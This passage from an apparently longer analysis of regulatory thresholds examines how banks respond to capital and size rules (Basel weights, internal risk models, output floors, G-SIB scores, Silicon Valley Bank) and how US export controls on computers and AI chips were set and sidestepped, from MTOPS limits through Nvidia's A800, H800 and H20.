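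The ordinary 364-day credit line kept its zero factor in 2004, as the rule's text in the Federal Register (2004) confirms. International standards raised it in stages. For a $100 million undrawn line to a company with a risk weight of 100 percent, an 8 percent requirement gives these amounts of capital:

| Standard | One year or less | More than one year | Bank can cancel at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
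| Basel I (1988) | $0 | $4.0 million | $0 |
| Basel II (2004) | $1.6 million | $4.0 million | $0 |
| Final Basel III (2017) | $3.2 million | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |

The current Basel standard applies a factor of 40 percent to ordinary commitments of any length, so a bank no longer saves capital by limiting a credit line to 364 days. It can still save $2.4 million in capital per $100 million committed by reserving the right to cancel at any time. That right reduces risk only if the bank is willing to use it, and a bank may hesitate to cut off an important customer.

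In 2009, the Basel Committee stopped distinguishing guarantees to conduits by maturity and set their factor at 50 percent, which it later raised to 100 percent. American regulators ended the exemption for conduit assets in 2010. These changes worked better than the 10 percent factor because they removed the feature that banks had been adjusting.

### Credit ratings

Most of the largest conduits held assets rated AAA, the highest grade. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings look like a better proxy than maturity because the agency has examined the risk. US regulators began to use ratings for securitised assets in 2001, and Basel II used them more widely. A securitised asset rated AAA had a risk weight of 20 percent, so a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 it held. The requirement rose to $8 for one rated BBB, which had a risk weight of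 100 percent.

The arranger of a securitisation can design it to reach a chosen rating, whereas a company is rated on a business that it runs for other reasons. The arranger pools many loans and divides the right to repayment into layers, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses and protects the senior one. If the senior tranche falls short of AAA, the arranger can make the junior tranche a little larger until the senior one qualifies. AAA debt is the cheapest to sell, so the arranger has a reason to make the junior tranche no larger than the agency's model requires, and senior tranches are deliberately bunched just above the AAA threshold.

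The safety of the senior tranche depends on whether the loans fail together. In a pool of ten $10 loans, suppose each has a 5 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing back. The junior tranche absorbs the first $30 of losses, so the senior tranche loses money only if at least four loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.1 percent. If instead the chance of default is 2 percent in nine years out of ten and 32 percent in the tenth, when there is a slump, the average is still 5 percent, but the senior tranche loses money about 4 percent of the time, roughly 40 times as often. An arranger who exploits a model that underestimates slumps can produce a great deal of AAA debt that is much riskier than its rating suggests.

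The German bank IKB sponsored a conduit with $16.7 billion of paper. About 95 percent of the conduit's assets were securities made by repackaging loans and other debt, and these securities were typically rated AAA. IKB needed a rescue at the end of July 2007, before the run on conduits had properly begun. An index of AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages later fell by up to 60 percent, although panic selling can push prices lower than eventual losses justify.

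In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered US agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Ordinary company loans kept the risk weight of 100 percent that they had carried since Basel I, whether the borrower was strong or weak. For securitisations, they introduced a formula in 2013. It starts from K, the share of capital that the whole pool would need if the bank held the loans directly, and adjusts it for W, the share of loans in serious arrears or default:

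A = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W

A tranche that takes losses below A needs a dollar of capital for every dollar of exposure. If a tranche lies wholly above A, let l and u be the distances from A to its lower and upper edges, as shares of the pool. Each dollar of an ordinary tranche then needs:

[0.5A / (u − l)] × (e^(−l/0.5A) − e^(−u/0.5A))

The bank must hold at least $1.60 of capital per $100 of the tranche. Suppose K is 8 percent for a pool of company loans, and a senior tranche takes losses only after the first 20 percent. With no loans in arrears, the formula gives less than the minimum, so the minimum applies. If 20 percent of the loans fall into serious arrears, A rises to 16.4 percent and the requirement rises to about $6.60 per $100.

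The formula has advantages over a rating because it uses facts about the pool, and nobody can get a better result by hiring a different agency. However, arrears rise only after borrowers have stopped paying, so the formula reacts late, much like the definitions of default in conduit contracts. The flat weight for company loans still takes no account of differences between borrowers.

### Banks' own risk models

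If every company loan needs the same capital, banks have a reason to prefer risky loans, which pay more interest. Banks already estimate each borrower's risk of default, and they know their customers better than any regulator does. Basel II therefore let banks with approved models use their own estimates to set risk weights. Safer loans would need less capital and riskier ones more, which is fairer to careful borrowers and discourages banks from seeking the riskiest loans in each category.

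The bank that produces the estimate gains if it is low, much as AI developers may gain from favourable assessments of their own models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found an unusually good way to test whether this matters. When Germany introduced Basel II, 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample chose to use models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others.

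The researchers looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of these banks. Each bank had to estimate the probability that the company would default within a year. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they were used to set capital requirements. For a typical loan, raising the estimate by that much would have increased the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. An unexpected recession cannot easily explain the gap, because the estimates compared were for the same company in the same year.

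In every year from 2008 to 2012, loans under the models defaulted more often than estimated. For the safest quarter of these loans, the banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but the actual rate was 0.53 percent. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76 percent) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans. Yet they charged higher average interest on loans under the models than on their other loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk, although the researchers had interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

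The models predicted which borrowers would default slightly better than the others did, even though the probabilities they gave were too low. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform, and the researchers did not find that banks cut their estimates for existing loans once a portfolio moved to the new system. A plausible explanation for the newer loans is that loan officers had less reason to record bad news that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, since the estimates became less reliable once they determined capital requirements.

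Underreporting was also greater at banks with less capital, which had more to gain from it. Banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. Some of that lending may have been valuable, but the study does not compare its value with the loss of safety.

### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee's main response in 2017 was an output floor. A bank may still use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights. If the standard weights give $1,000 million and the models give $500 million, the bank must use $725 million. With an 8 percent capital requirement, it needs $58 million of capital instead of $40 million.

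Lower estimates reduce a bank's capital requirement only until it reaches the floor. A bank whose honest estimates would put its requirement at 95 percent of the standard figure could report 80 percent and still be above the floor. That would cut its requirement by about a sixth, close to the top of the range that the German study found for a typical loan. The Committee also set a minimum of 0.05 percent for most estimates of default probability, but this would have made little difference to the safest German loans, whose average reported probability was already 0.06 percent.

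A higher floor would leave less room for this, but it would also bring back the coarse weights that models were meant to improve on. American law already goes further than the Basel standard, because large banks that use models must also meet the minimum ratios under the standard weights. Behn and colleagues saw their results as support for limits on models. In an earlier brief for the Cato Institute, they had been more sceptical of Basel III as a whole and argued that simpler rules would do more for stability than added complexity.

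The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. European banks objected that the standard weights assign the same 100 percent to most companies without a credit rating. The objection is serious in Germany, where only 0.1 percent of the companies in the study had a rating. The EU therefore allows banks, until the end of 2032, to calculate the floor using a weight of 65 percent for an unrated company if they estimate its default probability at no more than 0.5 percent. This concession relies on banks' estimates for loans with very low reported default probabilities, where the German banks underestimated risk most severely.

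## Bank size thresholds and systemic importance scores

Risk weights address the losses that a bank itself may suffer. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, American legislators also wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure would hurt everybody else. A bank is "too big to fail" if people expect a future government to rescue it. In *Over the Line*, a report for Congress, Labonte and Perkins (2021) point out that nobody can check this before the bank is in trouble. American law therefore relies mostly on total assets to identify such banks.

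Assets are a reasonable proxy because larger banks tend to trade more securities and derivatives and to hold less capital relative to their size. Larger banks can also better afford compliance. A rule that requires one extra accountant is a heavy burden for a bank with 20 employees but a trivial one for a bank with whole accounting departments.

Every bank already reports its assets each quarter, and the figure is fairly hard to manipulate. The main thresholds apply to a whole banking group, so a bank cannot avoid them by splitting itself in two, as a depositor might split $18,000 in cash to avoid a reporting threshold. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, also averages assets over four quarters for most purposes, so a bank gains little by shrinking for a few days.

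Total assets are a poor guide to the danger from banks that fail together. More than 1,000 mostly small institutions failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, which cost taxpayers about $124 billion by one estimate.

### Duties at each threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set its main threshold at $50 billion in assets. Banks above it had to undergo the Fed's stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession. They also had to write a "living will", a plan for winding themselves up, and meet new liquidity rules. The most important of these rules is the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

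Many people thought it made little sense to treat a $50 billion bank much like one of $800 billion. In 2018 Congress removed most of the duties between $50 billion and $100 billion, and in 2019 the Fed sorted the banks above $100 billion into four categories. The main changes were these:

| Total assets | Under the 2010 act and the rules that followed | Since the 2018 act and the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
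| $10 billion | CFPB supervision, a cap on debit card fees, a yearly stress test run by the bank, a risk committee | CFPB supervision and the fee cap |
| $50 billion | Yearly Fed stress test, living will, lighter liquidity coverage ratio | Risk committee and chief risk officer |
| $100 billion | Nothing further | Fed stress test every two years, yearly capital plan, internal liquidity tests |
| $250 billion | Full liquidity coverage ratio, extra leverage ratio, capital adjusted for price changes on some securities | Yearly Fed stress test, living will, reduced liquidity coverage ratio, extra leverage ratio |
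| $700 billion | Stricter leverage ratio | Full liquidity coverage ratio with daily reporting, capital adjusted for price changes on some securities |

A bank with more than $100 billion of assets also moves up a category if it has at least $75 billion of certain riskier business, such as short-term borrowing from financial markets. Northern Trust had about $150 billion of assets in 2021, but its overseas business put it under the rules for banks above $700 billion. The 2018 act also lets the Fed apply most of the stricter rules to an individual bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion of assets if that would make the bank or the financial system safer.

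### Banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion

*Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, by Fed economists Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), counts the banks within 20 percent of each threshold. Before the crisis, there were about 1.2 banks just below $10 billion for each one just above it, compared with 3.3 in 2015 to 2017. At $50 billion the ratio rose from 1.6 to 2.4, although only about five banks were in that range. At $25 billion, where no major requirements begin, the ratio was 1.4 in both periods.

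Most of these banks seem to have been waiting to cross the $10 billion threshold. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) compared banks near $10 billion with banks further away, before and after the act. Banks approaching the threshold slowed their growth, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. They cut back on securities, with no clear sign of a cut in lending, and their return on assets fell. They then crossed by buying other banks, in larger and riskier deals than before. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The evidence on growth is not conclusive, because the estimates lost statistical significance when the researchers compared each bank only with itself over time.

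Jumping well past the threshold makes sense if much of the compliance cost is fixed. A bank that would pay about the same with $10.1 billion in assets as with $13 billion does better to spread the cost over more assets. A threshold meant to limit the dangers of size can therefore reward merging over slow growth.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the bunching to work out what the rules cost. They treated the duties at each threshold as a tax on profits and looked for the tax rate that would explain the excess of banks just below it. Take the largest bank that still finds it worthwhile to hold back, and let x be the natural logarithm of its undistorted size divided by the threshold. The tax rate is then:

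τ = 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)

For small x this is close to ½x², the same square as in the simple bunching model. At $10 billion, banks held back if their natural size was up to about $11 billion. That makes x about 0.09 and the tax about 0.41 percent of profits. At $50 billion the range ended at about $52 billion, which implies a further 0.11 percent. A bank with $50 billion of assets earns about $800 million a year, so the two taxes together cost it $4.16 million, of which only about $0.9 million comes from the $50 billion threshold. (Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, a paper critical of such thresholds, mistakenly assigns the whole $4.16 million to that threshold.)

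This is far less than banks claim. Industry surveys that gave figures put the act's cost at 1.8 to 9.9 percent of profits. Banks that want relief have a reason to exaggerate, and the bunching estimate avoids that problem because it relies on what they did. But it could be too low, because the model assumes each bank freely chooses its best size, while Ballew and colleagues found that banks pause below the threshold and then jump past it. If banks can cross quickly by merging, few will be waiting below the threshold at any time, and the cost estimate will be low as a result.

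If the rules had caused the bunching, it should have shifted from below $50 billion to below the new thresholds after the 2018 act. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, found this pattern in filings from 2016 to 2023. Bunching below $50 billion declined, and banks grew past that size about twice as often. A new cluster appeared around $90 billion, and a weaker one below $250 billion.

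Five banks still grew past $100 billion under the new rules, compared with four before, and four grew past $250 billion, compared with two before. These numbers are too small to show much, particularly because pandemic relief payments and inflation were increasing every bank's deposits. There were too few banks at $700 billion to study.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023 with about $209 billion of assets. Its parent company had grown from $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. SVB took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

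SVB had put much of this money into long-term bonds, whose market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap nearly as large as its total shareholders' equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, together more than four-fifths of its deposits.

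On 12 March the government guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, which had about $110 billion of assets. To do so, officials used a legal exception reserved for threats to the whole financial system. The 2019 rules had put both banks in the least regulated of the four categories. SVB was therefore as dangerous as some banks with more than $250 billion of assets but exempt from many of their requirements.

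SVB was exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio because the rule covered banks of its size only if they had at least $50 billion of short-term market funding. Its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024. It could also leave changes in the market value of its bonds out of its capital calculation.

The Fed's April 2023 review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, put most of the blame on SVB's managers. It also blamed supervisors, who had left 31 findings against the bank unresolved, about three times as many as at similar banks. It argued that the 2018 act and the rules that followed had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes as Barr's predecessor, rejected that conclusion.

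The removed rules would probably not have prevented SVB's failure. The review estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9 percent short of the full liquidity coverage ratio in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. But under the older rules, a bank of its size with less than $10 billion of foreign exposure had to meet only 70 percent of the full requirement, and on these figures SVB would have met it. Even a bank that fully complied could not have paid out four-fifths of its deposits in two days. The Fed's severe stress scenarios in those years assumed falling interest rates, so stress tests using them would not have revealed the main problem. Neither the old nor the new capital rules counted losses on bonds that a bank planned to hold to maturity.

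Poor supervision is the better explanation for SVB's failure, because examiners already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and did not force it to fix them. But the thresholds also affected supervision. SVB moved to the Fed's team for large banks only in 2021, once its average assets over four quarters had passed $100 billion, and the new team needed time to examine it. Averaging protects against brief changes in size, but it delays the response to a bank that is growing very fast. The Fed could have used its designation power to apply stricter rules to SVB, but it did not.

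A threshold on the share of deposits above the insurance limit would have worked better here. It would have flagged SVB, and also Signature, where the share was about 90 percent. It might not flag the next bank to fail, since that failure may have another cause.

### Inflation, growth and indexing

A fixed dollar threshold falls relative to the economy as national income grows. If national income in current dollars grows by 5 percent a year, the threshold falls about 39 percent relative to that income in ten years. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the number of banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets rose substantially from 2009 to 2017, and that their combined assets also grew relative to national income. The Fed's rules on trading risk use an older threshold of $1 billion in trading positions, which had not changed since 1996.

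The pandemic caused the same kind of drift within a few months. People and companies deposited their relief money, and banks kept much of it in government bonds and at the Fed. These assets are very safe, but they count towards the thresholds as much as risky loans do. Regulators responded by letting banks with less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 use that year-end total for the thresholds until January 2022.

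The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation began to index some of its thresholds in November 2025. It raised the size at which a bank needs an independent audit from $500 million to $1 billion and tied future changes to consumer prices. In June 2026 two banking associations asked the Fed to raise its thresholds for large banks to account for growth and inflation since 2019 and to index them automatically afterwards, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026).

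By September the Fed was planning to raise the $700 billion threshold closer to $1 trillion, and to have some of the duties that start at $100 billion start closer to $150 billion, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that the Fed was still developing a proposal to index the fixed thresholds in its own rules every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Fed cannot change the $10 billion and $250 billion thresholds on its own, because Congress wrote them into law.

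Bowman argues that a fixed threshold makes compliance more burdensome for a bank whose relative size and risk have not changed. This is largely right, and it also supports her suggestion of indexing to national income instead of prices. The damage from a bank's failure depends on its size relative to the economy, and national income usually grows faster than prices. If national income grew 5 percent a year, a threshold that officials update every five years would still lose about 22 percent of its value relative to national income before each update.

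However, indexing only preserves the original threshold's relative level, so it helps only if that level was right. Signature would have been well below a $150 billion threshold when it failed. SVB tripled in size in two years, far faster than any index. Banks would probably also bunch below the new thresholds. A higher threshold would let banks pursue mergers they have been putting off. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion of assets announced only 33 acquisitions in ten years, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence data cited by Reuters. Supporters expect the mergers to produce stronger competitors for the four largest consumer banks, while critics expect less competition overall.

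### The score for global banks

For the very largest banks, regulators replaced the single number with a score. The Basel Committee designed it in 2011 to identify global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, which must hold extra capital. The score has five categories, each worth 20 percent:

- size;
- cross-border activity;
- interconnectedness, meaning lending to and borrowing from other financial firms;
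- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments;
- complexity, which includes the bank's derivatives.

Most categories contain several indicators. For each one, a bank's score is its share of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percent:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample)

A bank with 9 percent of the sample's derivatives scores 900 on the derivatives indicator. Its overall score is the weighted average of its indicator scores. A bank with 130 points or more is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and needs extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point at 230, 330 and 430 points, and by a full point at 530. National supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130.

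The score identifies some banks that a ranking by assets would miss. In 2020 the eight American G-SIBs were the country's six largest banks and the 11th and 15th largest. The two smaller ones, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, hold and process securities for investors around the world. But the score would not have identified SVB, which had few derivatives and little of the other business that the score counts. SVB was dangerous because its failure frightened depositors at similar banks, and none of the indicators measures that risk.

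### Shrinking at the end of the year

Banks reported most of the indicators for a single day at the end of the year. Suppose a bank has a systemic importance score of 335 and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. If its score falls by 6 points, its surcharge drops from 2 to 1.5 percent, and it needs $5 billion less capital. If equity costs 5 percentage points more than other funding, that saves the bank $250 million a year.

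The face value of a bank's derivatives makes up one-fifteenth of the score, so to lose 6 points the bank has to lower that indicator by 90 points. If the indicator starts at 900, the bank needs to cut the face value by 10 percent. It can do this in December by agreeing with other dealers to cancel contracts that offset each other. This hardly changes its risk and corresponds to a very low k in the bunching model.

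Banks do seem to lower their scores at year-end to reduce their capital requirements. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, found that American G-SIBs reduced their scores in the last quarter, mainly by cutting derivatives. Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found larger year-end reductions at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. A seasonal slowdown could explain some of the reductions, but it would not easily explain these differences between banks.

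Because the score measures each bank's share of the total, one bank's year-end cut raises the scores of the others. If every bank cut its derivatives by a tenth, all the shares would stay the same and no bank's capital requirement would fall. A bank that did not cut would look more important than it was. Behn and colleagues concluded that the practice both understates banks' importance and distorts their ranking.

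In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report most indicators as averages over the year. In the example, a 10 percent cut in derivatives that lasts only for December would lower the yearly average by about 0.8 percent and the overall score by half a point. The bank would have to keep the cut in place all year to lower its score by the full 6 points.

Averaging works better when banks take measurements more often. If the average used month-end figures, a bank could still lower its score by shrinking temporarily on those twelve dates. Daily figures would remove that opportunity but would cost more to collect. Averaging also cannot correct a poor indicator. For example, a bank that permanently cancels offsetting derivatives lowers its score all year with little change in risk.

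### American changes to the surcharge

American G-SIBs also calculate a second score and use whichever gives the higher surcharge. The second score replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term market funding, and it divides each bank's figures by fixed amounts instead of the current total for the sample. Hou and Warusawitharana noted that the international score has a form of indexing, because the sample total grows along with the banks. The second American score has no such adjustment, so it rises with inflation and growth.

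In March 2026 the Fed proposed indexing the surcharge to national income, according to Bloomberg's *US Fed proposes easing bank capital rules to free funds for lending* (2026). It also proposed surcharge steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. Smaller steps give banks less reason to stay below each threshold. In the bunching model, a step one-fifth the size narrows the affected range to about 45 percent of its former width. There would be five times as many thresholds, so more banks would be close to one, but the total capital they avoided holding would fall by more than half.

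These fixes were part of a package of proposals to lower capital requirements overall, by 4.8 percent for the largest banks. The Fed's board voted six to one to release the package for public comment, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Barr, who voted against it, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise". Large banks asked for a method that would lower their importance scores further, according to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), but by early December their executives and lawyers no longer expected major changes. Bowman said the Fed would finalise the surcharge rule shortly.

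## Export controls on computers and AI chips

The US government restricts exports of powerful computers because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. Officials usually can't see what a foreign buyer runs on a computer, so they use its speed as a proxy for its military value. Computers improve so quickly that a threshold covering only supercomputers one year may cover office computers a few years later, whereas inflation and growth erode a bank's asset threshold much more slowly.

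### Speed thresholds from 1992 to 2002

In the 1990s the Commerce Department measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the department's Bureau of Export Administration, sets out the calculation. An exporter could do it without running the machine, by working out how many operations each processor could perform per second, adjusting the result for the length of the numbers it worked on, and combining the processors' results into one figure.

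McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, traced the thresholds for Congress:

| Announced | MTOPS | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
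| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

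Officials raised the threshold to keep it above the performance of machines they thought they could no longer control. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the computer industry expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so the government set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS.

There is a good argument for this approach, because requiring a licence for a product widely sold abroad costs exporters money and protects nobody. But it ties the threshold to the market instead of the danger, as Defense Department officials acknowledged when they explained the 190,000 MTOPS level in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Computers at or below that level could meet 98 percent of the department's own military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that an effective speed of just 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear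 weapons designers.

The approach also depends on correctly forecasting which computers will be available. In December 2001 the White House told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available within months. It named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making such a server by May 2002. The forecast had come from the industry, whose lobby group had asked for the higher threshold, and Commerce had not checked it independently.

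Exporters warned that foreign competitors would take the market unless the threshold was raised. But in 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old threshold of 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved 15 of them. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. Technical progress explains much of the rise in these thresholds, but officials also raised this one before there was much export demand for computers that powerful.

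### Clusters of uncontrolled computers

A buyer could also connect many small computers into a cluster and divide a large calculation among them. Commerce rated each machine separately, so each could stay under the threshold, much as a depositor can split cash into smaller deposits to avoid a report. By 2000, people had used readily available parts to build clusters with a combined rating of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

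It was less clear whether a cluster was really equivalent to the computers that the controls covered. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without vendor software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer, while the State Department argued that clusters had made effective control impossible.

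The State Department's view held up better. According to Commerce's comments in GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), clusters made up 360 of the 500 machines on the November 2005 Top500 list, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The ranking uses a single benchmark, though, and a cluster that does well on it may do poorly on problems where the processors constantly exchange data.

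Upgrades created a similar gap. A manufacturer could ship a computer with one processor and three empty slots, and the customer could later fill the slots with processors that were not subject to export controls. In 1998 GAO recommended that the agencies consider rating each computer at the highest speed it could reach through upgrades, but the agencies did not examine that option.

### The 2006 change of metric

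By then almost nobody defended MTOPS as a measure. It gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had learned to perform quickly for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that this overstated some machines' scientific computing ability by as much as a factor of two. (The bureau, usually called BIS, is the former Bureau of Export Administration under a new name.)

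BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, performed better in many military applications. The new threshold was 0.75. An ordinary machine with a peak rate of 2 trillion operations per second scored 0.6 and needed no licence, while a vector machine with the same peak scored 1.8 and needed one.

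This probably ranked computers better, but it also loosened the controls. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for countries such as China, India and Russia, with extensive conditions. Only one of them would have needed a licence under the new threshold. GAO could not establish why the agencies had chosen 0.75, because they had not recorded how they reached it.

The threshold for the new metric also had to be raised over time. Commerce predicted in 2006 that licence applications would fall and then rise again as computers improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the threshold again in a 2016 rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

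BIS had considered formulas that included the speed of a computer's memory or of the connections between its processors. It rejected them because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Later thresholds for AI chips used both speeds.

### The October 2022 test for AI chips

In October 2022 BIS introduced controls meant to slow China's development of advanced AI. These apply to the speed of a chip, not to training compute. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others, so slow connections can leave fast chips waiting. The rule therefore required a licence only for chips that met both of these conditions:

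- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number;
- an interconnect speed, or rate of data transfer with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its interconnect speed was exactly 600 GB/s. Commerce would normally refuse a licence to sell such a chip to China.

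This score counts the operations on short numbers that BIS had removed from its computer metric in 2006. Both choices were reasonable, because simulations of physical systems often need 64-bit precision, whereas AI models work well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

The joint test had the same weakness as the 2007 payday loan definition, because a seller could avoid the rule by failing just one condition. About a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its interconnect speed reduced to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a version of its newer and much faster H100 that kept the H100's speed on AI calculations but reduced interconnect speed from 900 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia could make this change without designing a new processor, so k in the bunching model was low.

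The H800's slower connections lengthen training, but often not by much. Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds of calculation and then 1 second of data transfer on H100s. On H800s the transfer takes 2.25 seconds, so the whole step takes about 11 percent longer. Developers can reduce the delay by transferring some data while the chips are calculating.

### Total processing performance and performance density

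BIS removed the interconnect test in October 2023. It kept the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area.

The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 814 square millimetres of silicon:

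TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

For data-centre chips going to China, the thresholds were:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may require a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may require a licence |

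The A800 and H800 had the same processing scores as the A100 and H100, so the new rule covered both.

Performance density partly addressed the problem of clusters. Without it, a company could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and its customer could reconnect them. If an H100 were divided into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979, but its performance density would still be 19.4, so BIS would normally refuse a licence. Ten equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside the rule, but they would need many more connections between them.

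Adding a second metric narrowed the 2022 rule but broadened the 2023 rule. In 2022 a chip had to exceed both thresholds before the rule applied, so Nvidia could also avoid it by staying under the interconnect threshold. In 2023 a dense chip could need a licence even if its TPP was below 4,800, so keeping TPP under that threshold was no longer always enough to avoid the rule.

### Why the H20 passed

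Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 threshold. It has as much silicon as the H100, so its performance density is about 2.9. The rule covered chips with a TPP below 2,400 only if their density was at least 3.2, so Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without notifying BIS.

Nvidia switched off or slowed down much of the H20's processing capacity, which lowered the chip's density because all of the silicon still counted towards the area. Nvidia therefore had to give up far more than it had with the H800. The H20's processing score was only 15 percent of the H100's.

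The 2023 thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. The H20 had a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. It also had the full interconnect speed of 900 GB/s.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a developer runs a finished model. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each new token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusted. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total. For a single user, reading them once takes:

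H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds, or about 57 tokens per second

H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 0.0209 seconds, or about 48 tokens per second

The H20 takes only about 0.0005 seconds to do the calculation for each token, so its slow processing hardly matters. It is about 19 percent faster than the H100 on this task.

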